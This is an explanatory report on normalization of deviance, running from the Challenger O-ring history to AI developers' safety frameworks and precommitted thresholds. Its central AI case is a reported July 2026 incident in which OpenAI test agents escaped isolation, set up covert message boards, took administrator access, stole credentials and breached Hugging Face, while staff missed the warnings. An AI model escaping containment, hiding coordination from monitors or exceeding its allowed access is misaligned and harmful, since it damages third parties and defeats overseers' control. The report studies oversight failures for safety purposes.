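# How AI developers can guard against normalization of deviance: organizational countermeasures and the evidence for them

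## What is normalization of deviance, and why might AI developers need defences against it?

Normalization of deviance occurs when an organization gradually comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault its engineers had known about for years. Safety researchers have since applied the idea to oil refineries, hospitals, railways and nuclear plants. More recently, writers on AI have applied it to the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

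"Deviance" here means departing from the organization's own standard, which people can do without breaking a rule or hiding anything. In Vaughan's account of NASA, the people involved mostly followed the rules.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle lifted off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built from steel segments. At each joint, a primary and a backup rubber O-ring kept the burning gas inside. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Any burn mark on a ring was therefore a departure from the design. An early warning had come in a 1977 pressure test, when the joint opened under load although engineers had calculated that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the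 design "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo, but it was not changed.

Damage in flight first appeared on the second mission, in November 1981, when gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. No one mentioned it at the readiness review for the next flight. When erosion recurred in February 1984, Thiokol's engineers analysed it. They calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone. On the basis of that margin, about five per cent, NASA accepted the risk of erosion on future flights.

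In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch to that date. Gas blew past the primary rings in two of the joints between booster segments, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Thiokol, the booster contractor, concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". That April a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, though the latest model's maximum was 0.070 inches. NASA's Marshall center then placed a formal constraint on launches, but its booster manager waived it for each flight. In a teleconference on the night of 27 January 1986, Thiokol engineers argued against launching Challenger. It took off the next day with the joints at 31°F. A booster joint failed, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

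Someone saw the damage at every stage, and from 1984 on someone also analysed it. But reviewers stopped judging erosion of the rings against the design, which allowed none, and began judging it against the damage that earlier flights had survived. The Commission found that reviewers often dismissed later erosion as "within the data base" of experience, and that only anomalies outside that experience were still actively tracked.

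NASA loosened its standards in the same way for the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines, which were unrelated to the O-rings. The physicist and Commission member Feynman traced the changes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. NASA seems to have begun with the practice of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Under that practice, engineers could certify an engine for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice that long without failure, and a cracked blade counted as a failure. Then blades cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit. Finally, NASA argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition.

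Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan disagreed. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her view that nobody was gambling, because engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced both managers and engineers that it was safe to fly. Her later chapter, *System Effects*, explains why they did not recognize the warnings. Some warnings were mixed, since a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which suggested that a fix had worked. Others were weak, because an event outside the accepted range seemed too odd to happen again. Once erosion was frequent enough, it became routine, and they took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

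The tests and calculations in the record favour Vaughan on motive, but Feynman was right about the flawed reasoning. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment. But a bridge beam that has cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor left, since nobody designed it to crack. People can sincerely believe a bad inference. This affects the choice of remedy because the threat of punishment may stop people who knowingly take risks, but it does little to those who think they are being careful.

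### What 24 safe flights could show

Before the Challenger accident, NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights were likely under either estimate, so the flight record gave little evidence for one over the other.

Call the chance of loss on each flight p. If flights are alike and independent, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24. A standard way to ask how bad p could be, given a clean record, is to find the value at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

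(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 12%, so 24 successes were statistically compatible with losing one shuttle in every eight or nine flights. A clean run of 24 had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and a 99.98% chance if management's figure of 1 in 100,000 was right. The record was therefore less than 1.3 times as likely under management's figure as under the engineers', though the two figures differ by a factor of a thousand. Bringing the upper bound down to 1 in 100 would have taken 299 flights without a loss, and bringing it down to 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000.

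Even the 12% bound is optimistic, because it assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones. Challenger flew 22 degrees colder than any shuttle before it. Counting only losses also leaves out the most useful evidence, the near misses. The Presidential Commission counted heat damage to the rings on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. The night before the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damage, among which temperature seemed to make no difference.

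The same arithmetic applies to any organization that cites its record as evidence of safety. A company that had released 24 AI models without a catastrophe could claim the same 12% ceiling, but only if the next model were no more dangerous than the previous 24.

### Why organizations drift

Any organization can make a single bad inference. Theories of drift try to explain why such errors repeatedly favour less caution and gradually reduce safety margins, in small steps that each seem reasonable.

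The safety scientist Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known model of how organizations drift toward unsafe work in his 1997 paper *Risk management in a dynamic society*. He started from the observation that large accidents kept happening despite every effort to design safer systems. Psych Safety's summary of the paper describes a space of possible ways of working, bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers push staff away from bankruptcy, and staff push themselves away from unbearable workload. Everyday adjustments are close to random, but these two pressures move them toward the safety boundary. People feel exhaustion and lack of money every day, but they may not see the safety boundary until somebody crosses it.

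A simulation study, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, turned these forces into equations and reproduced the drift in a variety of scenarios. This tests whether the theory is internally consistent, but it cannot show that real organizations behave this way, because the modellers built the pressures into the equations.

Sidney Dekker, another safety scientist, calls the process "drift into failure" and stresses that each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify. He also doubts the usual measure of safety, the absence of incidents and injuries. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, observed that industries that use this measure are sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents.

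*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes that Vaughan and Dekker describe into four mechanisms, all of which were present in the shuttle programme.

Production pressure is the incentive to remove the friction that safety work causes. Over time it shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution, who then have to prove the danger. NASA needed to keep to its schedule partly to secure its yearly funding from Congress. According to Vaughan, the agency stopped flying for clear threats such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay its schedule and spend money to thoroughly analyze ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate.

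Past success can create false assurance because people infer from it that a system is safe. The arithmetic in the previous section undercuts that inference. NASA made this mistake with more than the O-rings. It declared the shuttle "operational" after four flights, although the craft was still experimental and had anomalies on every mission.

Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an organization's structure hides how serious a problem is, even when no one conceals anything. Reports lose detail as they move up the hierarchy. In February 1985, the booster project office had an 18-page briefing on O-ring erosion that listed low temperature as a concern. The top-level review received only one chart on the subject, and it didn't mention temperature. The Presidential Commission concluded that those who decided to launch Challenger did not know the recent history of the O-rings.

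Weakened oversight means that the people who should check the work have come to depend on those they check. NASA's internal safety staff got their money and authority from the agency they oversaw and could not run independent tests. After many hours of testimony, the Presidential Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Barkett and colleagues consider Boeing the most developed case. Its employees, acting as representatives of the FAA, did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. One of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019.

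### How far the pattern extends

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 was a second case at NASA. A piece of foam insulation damaged the shuttle's wing, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions, and only months before the accident NASA had downgraded the problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item".

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest survey outside spaceflight. It covers 33 papers on high-risk industries, found through a search of four databases, and leaves out those that discussed only the shuttle. The review identifies seven recurring components: a dulled sense of risk, production pressure, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of negative consequences, and the response, or lack of response, to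 early warnings. Its examples are of routine work. Train drivers on some routes run under caution signals for whole journeys, and clinicians disconnect monitors before a patient has fully woken to free the operating room sooner. The emphasis varied by industry. Of the 14 healthcare papers, 11 discussed production pressure but only three discussed a dulled sense of risk, which appeared in eight of the nine papers on energy and process plants.

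This review is too weak to support Barkett and colleagues' claim that it provides consistent evidence of the dynamics in every sector examined. Sedlar and colleagues searched for the concept by name, so they collected papers whose writers already found it useful. Most of those papers were conceptual or reworked secondary data, one person did the coding, and the resulting framework remains untested, as the reviewers acknowledge. The review does establish that people in many industries recognise the pattern in their own work, but not which remedies stop normalization or how often it ends in an accident. Sedlar and colleagues say they are unable to offer specific interventions.

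Several of the papers report that a new protective measure can make people feel safer and so encourage them to skip older precautions, which should worry anyone who designs remedies.

### How a developer decides to train, use and release a model

A frontier developer commits computing power to train a model, and its researchers test versions of the model during training. Staff then use the model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, often before anyone outside has access. Finally, the developer releases the model to selected customers or the public. Launch review is the developer's process for deciding whether to approve a model for training, internal use or release.

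Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developer usually defines a capability threshold in advance, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and then tests whether the model reaches it. If it does, the developer must stop or add safeguards, such as filters against misuse, restrictions on who has access, or monitoring of what the model does. Some launch reviews also call for a safety case, a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that it is safe enough to proceed with the launch.

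A relaxation is any decision that loosens one of these precautions. It may be a change to the rule, an exception for one model, or a new interpretation of the threshold.

A similar story to that of the O-rings is easy to imagine at an AI developer. Suppose a test shows that a model occasionally opens files outside its assigned workspace. The team investigates, judges the behaviour harmless, writes it up and releases the model, and nothing bad happens. The next model does the same thing somewhat more often. Without anyone lying or ignoring a test result, the reviewers now compare it with its predecessor rather than with the original expectation that no model would do this at all.

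### The case that AI developers are already drifting

Writers on AI security made a version of this argument before Barkett and colleagues. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shared an essay by Johann Rehberger about companies that let AI models take consequential actions based on untrusted text, where an attacker can hide instructions. Most of the time no attack comes, and Rehberger says vendors then lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

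Barkett and colleagues, writing in September 2026, extend the charge from products to how developers make decisions in general. They find production pressure in the commercial race between a handful of companies and in the rivalry between the United States and China. They find false assurance where developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. As evidence of structural secrecy, they cite safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their companies put products first. They regard oversight as perhaps the weakest point, because the companies that write the safety frameworks also run the tests and enforce the results. They cite only one operational failure at an AI company, OpenAI's July 2026 security incident, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment.

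The evidence is uneven. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for the claim that the burden of proof in AI has already shifted onto those who urge caution. Three of these appeared between 2014 and 2018 and concern races to build AI in general, so they can help explain why a shift would be likely but cannot document one at a company in 2026. For historical cases, Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. All three ended in disaster, so the sample excludes organizations that faced the same pressures and never had an accident. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show how the dynamics operate but not how often they end in failure.

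Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge other limits. Their argument rests on an analogy that is strained in places. An engineer can measure the erosion on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly at all. AI developers also talk about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The most serious limit is that the same public record fits two explanations. A company that rewrites its safety framework may be lowering its standards to keep up with rivals, or it may have learned that an early rule was badly drawn. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information, and if they are normalizing deviance, the revisions should follow competitive events and grow more permissive over time. The test is good in principle, but a rival's launch and new safety results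 may well arrive in the same month, and a company can then cite whichever it prefers as the reason for a revision.

Nobody has shown that frontier developers are normalizing deviance in Vaughan's sense, but the argument for defences does not depend on such proof. The conditions that preceded drift elsewhere are present to some degree, people inside a drifting organization have trouble noticing the drift, and conclusive evidence tends to come from an accident. These are reasons to put inexpensive precautions in place early, though they are weaker reasons for very expensive ones.

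### Which remedy answers which mechanism

Safety science offers a handful of organizational remedies, each aimed at a particular mechanism. The first is based on Rasmussen's argument in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* that managers in a competitive business will adapt and optimize endlessly, so they need visible indicators of where safe conditions end.

| Remedy | Mechanism it should interrupt | How it should work |
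|---|---|---|
| Thresholds fixed in advance | False assurance from success | Reviewers compare each model with a limit set before the results came in, and not with the last model that did no harm |
| Written justification and formal approval of every relaxation | Production pressure | Whoever wants to loosen a safeguard has to make the case, and a named person answers for the decision |
| Waivers that expire, kept in a single registry | False assurance from success | Permission lapses unless someone argues for it afresh, and managers can see how many exceptions are open at once |
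| Rotating or outside reviewers | Weakened oversight | People who did not accept the earlier departures, and do not depend on the launch, judge the evidence |
| A formal channel for dissent | Structural secrecy | An objection reaches the people who decide without shrinking on the way, and gets a written answer |

None of these removes production pressure at its source, which was partly Congress and the White House for NASA and is partly competitors and investors for AI companies. They are also all procedures, and NASA already had launch constraints, written waivers and a four-tier Flight Readiness Review that Vaughan describes as adversarial and open to all. Reviewers still accepted the erosion each time, because the people at the top relied on analysis from below, and having followed every rule made them more confident that the shuttle was safe. Barkett and colleagues likewise conclude that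 new rules alone are unlikely to be enough when normalization happens through rule-following. Much therefore depends on details that a policy document can easily leave vague, above all who has the power to change a limit and what happens by default when nobody acts.

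## How were early warnings missed before OpenAI's July 2026 security incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident has the most detailed public record of any case at an AI developer in which staff saw warnings and did not act on them, so it is useful for learning what a countermeasure has to catch.

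Most of that record comes from an OpenAI technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Staff had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each model ran as many agents, copies that each use software tools to work through a task. OpenAI intended to keep these agents off the open internet and apart from one another.

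### What people at OpenAI saw, and when

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. The notes grew into a message board, and by 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of disallowed internet access, but the work continued by default. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom the team told, or who could have halted the work because of what the team saw. It also has not described any rule at that time that would have required a halt.

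The second warning came on 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the package service. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network, and security responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. The responders now knew about the board too. As before, the run would continue unless someone chose to stop it. The responders could have recommended stopping it, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice and does not say who received it.

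Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package service and took it down. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and they opened a security incident. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and built a fresh copy, which incidentally erased the message board. According to METR, it also paused some evaluations. Restarting required someone's approval, so this time the default favoured caution.

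OpenAI gave that approval on 7 July, and researchers launched ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI has not said who gave the approval or what evidence they needed. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But one team had seen the board about six weeks earlier, and on-call responders had learned of it ten days earlier.

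Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board the same day. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody at OpenAI knew, so nobody there could decide how to respond. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

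Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring alert led responders to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. This activity was separate from the Hugging Face attack, and without it OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the monitoring tool. This time responders stopped the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they matched stolen credentials with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

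Shutting everything down took even longer. OpenAI reported that the main model's family had been shut down by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July, but found one more copy running on 29 July, 64 days after the first sighting.

### What OpenAI says it missed

In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), instead uses "should have", which describes a failure rather than an opportunity. OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

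OpenAI gives two main explanations. First, the behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety incident or security incident, and recognising it took expertise from several teams. Second, OpenAI's existing automated monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes while working), covered many training runs and most internal coding but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI tuned its monitoring after the incident to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred.

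When OpenAI reviewed past reasoning, it also found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more during one training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Someone could have measured this trend at the time.

Besides pausing some training, OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, doubt alone should be enough to pause a run. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old ones were vague.

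### What outsiders could check

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay them, but it let them use its models for free for the analysis. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway.

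The most telling missed warning is a single transcript from 26 June, the day before the on-call decision. In it, the agent that first gained administrator access describes, in plain language, other agents building a bulletin board and helping one another. Anyone who opened the file could have read this. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR does not report when the researchers learned this, and it matters a good deal whether they knew in June or only in August.

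METR cannot vouch for the organizational timeline, however, so the account of who knew what, and when, rests almost entirely on OpenAI's word. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The May sightings, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it says so. METR adds that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, although it stands by its findings.

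Critics have found other gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR partly fills this gap. It found that the agents were limited to one intended flaw and warned in their instructions that any other approach would fail. A more serious omission came to light in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, in a very similar sequence of events. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, which makes it hard to treat OpenAI's list of early warnings as complete.

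Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents draws attention away from managers, who set the goals and guardrails and decided to resume work. They see no evidence that OpenAI was unable to control the agents, and they want investigators to start from the company's decisions. The timeline supports this focus, since people at OpenAI twice saw agents breaking the rules and let the work go on. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, which may reveal the internal messages that both reports lack.

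### Does the label fit?

OpenAI's standard was that the agents should be isolated, and staff saw that they were not.

It is harder to establish that staff had come to accept the departure. The on-call decision of 27 June looks like acceptance. OpenAI also describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a long-standing problem in all current frontier models. Staff who had watched models cheat for years may have taken the message board for more of the same, much as NASA's reviewers treated erosion within past experience as normal. This is a guess, because OpenAI has published nothing about what staff were thinking. A test that asks agents to hack will also set off alarms that look like hacking, and most of them may mean little. Without knowing how many similar alerts came to nothing that month, an outsider cannot say whether the advice was careless or a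 reasonable call that turned out badly.

The restart on 7 July fits poor information flow better than normalization of deviance, because leaders had never heard of the message board and so could not have grown used to it. This is closer to Vaughan's structural secrecy, which can feed normalization but calls for a different remedy. A stricter threshold doesn't help if leaders never receive the measurement. OpenAI's repair in July does resemble the shuttle programme in another way, since the company fixed the fault it had found and then assumed the system was sound again.

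Another possible explanation is that the attack was new. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorization, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. But The Decoder pointed out that independent tests, including some by the UK AI Security Institute, had already shown that frontier models without safeguards could find flaws in real software and build working exploits. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Novelty can explain why nobody expected hundreds of agents to cooperate, but not why work continued in late May after a team saw internet access that OpenAI had forbidden.

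The available evidence best supports poor information flow as the explanation for the missed warnings. Normalization of deviance is a plausible explanation for the June decision, but it is unproven, and six weeks is a short time for a standard to erode. The incident therefore only partly supports Barkett and colleagues' argument.

### Where a countermeasure could have changed the course

What follows is inference from the published dates.

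In late May, the most useful measure would have been a deadline for resolving reports of disallowed internet access. If anyone who saw such access had to log it, and work stopped after, say, three days unless a named person had resolved the entry, someone with authority would have learned of it about a month before the June alert. The main weakness of this measure is that a team that considers the access unimportant may never log it.

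Requiring a written justification on 27 June might have changed the outcome. The on-call staff would have had to explain why a run could continue when its agents were communicating without permission and moving through the network. They might have written that such behaviour was normal for a hacking test, and a busy manager might have agreed. Even then, the leaders handling the outage on 5 July would have had a written record of the message board, and that alone could have changed how they understood the outage.

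The strongest case is for an outside review before the restart on 7 July. Work had already stopped, so a review would only have prolonged the delay, and it had only to establish what the agents had been doing with the package service. A reviewer with no stake in the evaluation who asked for the transcript of the agent that first gained administrator access would have read about the bulletin board. Discovering that the board existed would have taken far less work than reconstructing the July attack, which took METR's team six days and a great deal of AI assistance. The reviewer would have needed access to the transcripts and the power to hold up the restart. An outsider given only a summary of the outage would probably have approved the restart, as the leaders did.

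None of these measures would have helped between 8 and 19 July, because they all depend on someone noticing something first. Only better monitoring could have shortened that eleven-day period.

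## How can a safety threshold be fixed in advance so that it is hard to move?

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge, while a test was running, whether the agents were doing something bad enough to stop the test. With precommitment, an organization decides what result will stop the work before anyone knows which project will suffer, and it makes that decision hard to change later.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the general argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government may sincerely resolve not to build flood defences for houses on a flood plain. But once people live there, building the defences is the better choice, and people move in because they can foresee this. An AI company may be just as sincere in resolving not to release a model that fails a certain test. That resolution is harder to keep once the company has spent a great deal on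 the model and a competitor is already selling a rival.

Suppose a manager moves a limit whenever the gain from going ahead looks larger than the expected harm plus the difficulty of changing the rule. In an organization that is drifting, the expected harm looks smaller after every uneventful launch, while the gain stays the same. Eventually only the difficulty of changing the rule keeps the manager from moving the limit. The kind of difficulty also matters, because a tedious form deters good and bad revisions alike, while a month's delay and a demand for new evidence mostly deter revisions that somebody wants for this week's launch.

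How tightly a limit binds depends on details that are easy to leave out of a policy:

- whether an instrument can read the trigger or someone has to interpret it
- whether crossing it stops the work or only calls a meeting
- who may amend it
- how long an amendment takes
- who has to be told
- whether there is an escape clause, and how wide it is

Two companies could publish the same number and differ on all six.

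### NASA's launch commit criteria

Launch commit criteria are conditions that must hold before a rocket may launch, and some of them concern lightning. Apollo 12 triggered lightning during its ascent in 1969 and survived, but in 1987 an uncrewed rocket, Atlas/Centaur-67, triggered lightning that destroyed it. NASA (2023) publishes the current limits in its *Standard for Lightning Launch Commit Criteria for Space Flight*, which the Space Force and the FAA also use.

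The triggers and their exceptions are numerical. If a ground sensor within five nautical miles of the flight path measures an electric field of 1,500 volts per metre or more, the launch must wait until 15 minutes after the last such reading. After lightning within ten nautical miles, it must wait 30 minutes. The launch operator needs "clear and convincing evidence" that no criterion is violated, so it cannot launch if data are missing. If it is unclear which of several rules applies, the operator must follow all of them. Nobody may switch off a working instrument to make a limit appear satisfied.

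An operator who wants a different rule must show clearly and convincingly that it is at least as safe as the existing one. NASA's Technical Authority, a line of engineers separate from programme management, must formally approve any changes to the rules for a particular programme. Whoever has final authority over the launch must hold it for a lightning hazard even if no rule mentions that hazard, but cannot go ahead when a rule forbids it.

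The space shuttle's weather limits "shall not be waived", according to NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background*, in the edition for a 2009 flight. Crews could not begin filling the main tank if the temperature had averaged below 41.3°F over the previous 24 hours, or if it had dropped below 33°F at any time. The second figure is the freezing point plus one degree for instrument error. NASA chose conservative limits, rather than the breaking point of any particular part, so that no team would have to do a thermal analysis in real time, which is roughly what Thiokol's engineers had to attempt the night before Challenger flew. NASA also decided in advance how a violation could be cleared. If the air temperature later stayed below the minimum for launch for more than 30 minutes, staff added up the heat lost and regained in five-minute steps, and the violation cleared only when the total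 turned positive.

The booster manager kept waiving the launch constraint on the O-rings. That constraint differed from these later weather rules mainly in who could lift it and how quickly.

According to NASA, no rocket launched in the United States has triggered or intercepted lightning since the criteria came into rigorous use after the 1987 loss. That record covers far more launches than the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger. However, there is no comparison group of rockets launched without the criteria, and weather radar improved over the same decades. The record suggests that the limits are strict enough, but it cannot show whether they are stricter than necessary.

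NASA has changed launch limits. Hydrogen leaked during fuelling for Artemis I, the 2022 test flight of its Moon rocket. The agency later raised the permitted concentration in the cavity around the fuelling connection from 4%, a figure inherited from the shuttle, to 16%, according to the news article *NASA has a new problem to fix*. Engineers had put hydrogen into a test version of the cavity and could not ignite it at 16%. In February 2026, a leak reached the new limit during a rehearsal for Artemis II. The team stopped the flow and reversed it, according to Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026), and the launch slipped to March at the earliest.

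NASA's fourfold increase in a limit that had become inconvenient closely resembles the case of the shuttle's turbine blades. But NASA made this change between missions, and it tested the hazard directly instead of citing flights that had survived. A reviewer should still question the new limit because it equals the concentration tested, and the public explanation mentions no margin between the two.

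### The limits in a nuclear plant's licence

The operator of a US nuclear plant cannot loosen the plant's safety limits on its own, even after years of running safely close to them, because they are part of its operating licence. The operator derives the limits from an analysis of what the plant can withstand. In an example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), if the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that becomes the limit. Once the NRC approves these limits, called "technical specifications", they are attached to the licence.

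The governing federal regulation, *Technical specifications*, arranges the limits in layers. A safety limit protects a physical barrier against the release of radioactivity. Automatic devices must be set to act early enough to correct a problem before the plant reaches that limit. Other conditions set the minimum equipment that must be working for the plant to operate. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, and investigate and record the cause. The operator may not restart the reactor until the NRC authorizes it. By contrast, OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July with approval from inside the company.

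To change a specification, the operator applies for a licence amendment, sends a copy to the state government and analyses whether the change involves a "significant hazards consideration". Under *Issuance of amendment* in the eCFR, it does if it would significantly raise the probability or consequences of an accident already studied, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. The public then normally has 30 days to comment. If the change meets any of these criteria, people have the right to seek a hearing before the NRC decides, except in imminent danger.

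The NRC has a faster route for emergencies, such as when a plant would otherwise have to shut down, but the operator must explain why it could not have avoided the situation. According to the procedure reproduced by FindLaw, the NRC will refuse to skip public comment if the operator created the emergency by applying late, which a company in a hurry might otherwise be tempted to do.

Amendments are not rare, and the NRC has to publish a regular list of those it has issued or proposes to issue. Its April 2026 notice gave the public until 14 May to comment. An amendment that passes the three tests can take effect even while a request for a hearing is pending, but the procedure prevents quick or private changes.

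The limits still have two exceptions. An operator may depart from its specifications without permission when it must act immediately to protect public health and safety, and it can ask the NRC not to enforce a limit for a short time. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) explains that a reactor is safest either shut down or running at power, and that moving between the two adds some risk. A forced shutdown over a minor fault can therefore be riskier than a few more days of running.

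The NRC measures the added risk as the rise in the yearly chance of core damage multiplied by the time requested. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance is normally 1 in 100,000 a year and rises to 3 in 100,000 while a pump is out of service. Three extra days then add

(0.00003 − 0.00001) × 3/365 ≈ 0.00000016

or about 1 in 6 million. The operator must also take compensating measures, such as posting fire watches, and show no net increase in risk. The need must have been unforeseen and hard to avoid, and the licence itself does not change. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules* (2026) reports that the NRC expects about four such requests a year. With more than 90 reactors in operation, that is few enough for the clause to have stayed an exception.

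Even when an outside body controls a limit, others can pressure that body to loosen it. In July 2026, following a presidential order, the NRC proposed letting companies offer alternatives to many fixed numerical criteria and make more low-risk changes without prior approval. Its chairman said the package would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC argues that many of the old numbers reflect what people knew when they wrote the rules, and it would leave existing plants' licensing bases in place. This argument may well be right, but a regulator whose standards had drifted would sincerely believe it too, so the evidence behind each alternative matters more than the general case for flexibility.

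### Error budgets in software

Launch criteria and licence limits suit hazards that should never occur. Online services fail a little all the time, and software engineers have built a threshold around that fact. Site reliability engineering, a discipline that Google developed for running large services, starts from a target such as 99.9% availability over 28 days. The remaining 0.1% is the "error budget":

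28 × 24 × 60 = 40,320 minutes, and 40,320 × 0.001 ≈ 40 minutes

A 99.99% target would leave about four minutes.

*The Site Reliability Workbook* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2018), written largely by Google engineers, includes a model policy. If a service has used up its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all releases and changes, except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, about eight minutes, requires a written analysis. Because the four-week window rolls forward, a 50-minute outage on 1 March would keep releases frozen until 29 March even if the service ran perfectly in between.

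This gives product developers, who normally push for speed, their own reason to be careful, because a sloppy release this week can use up the minutes they need for the next one.

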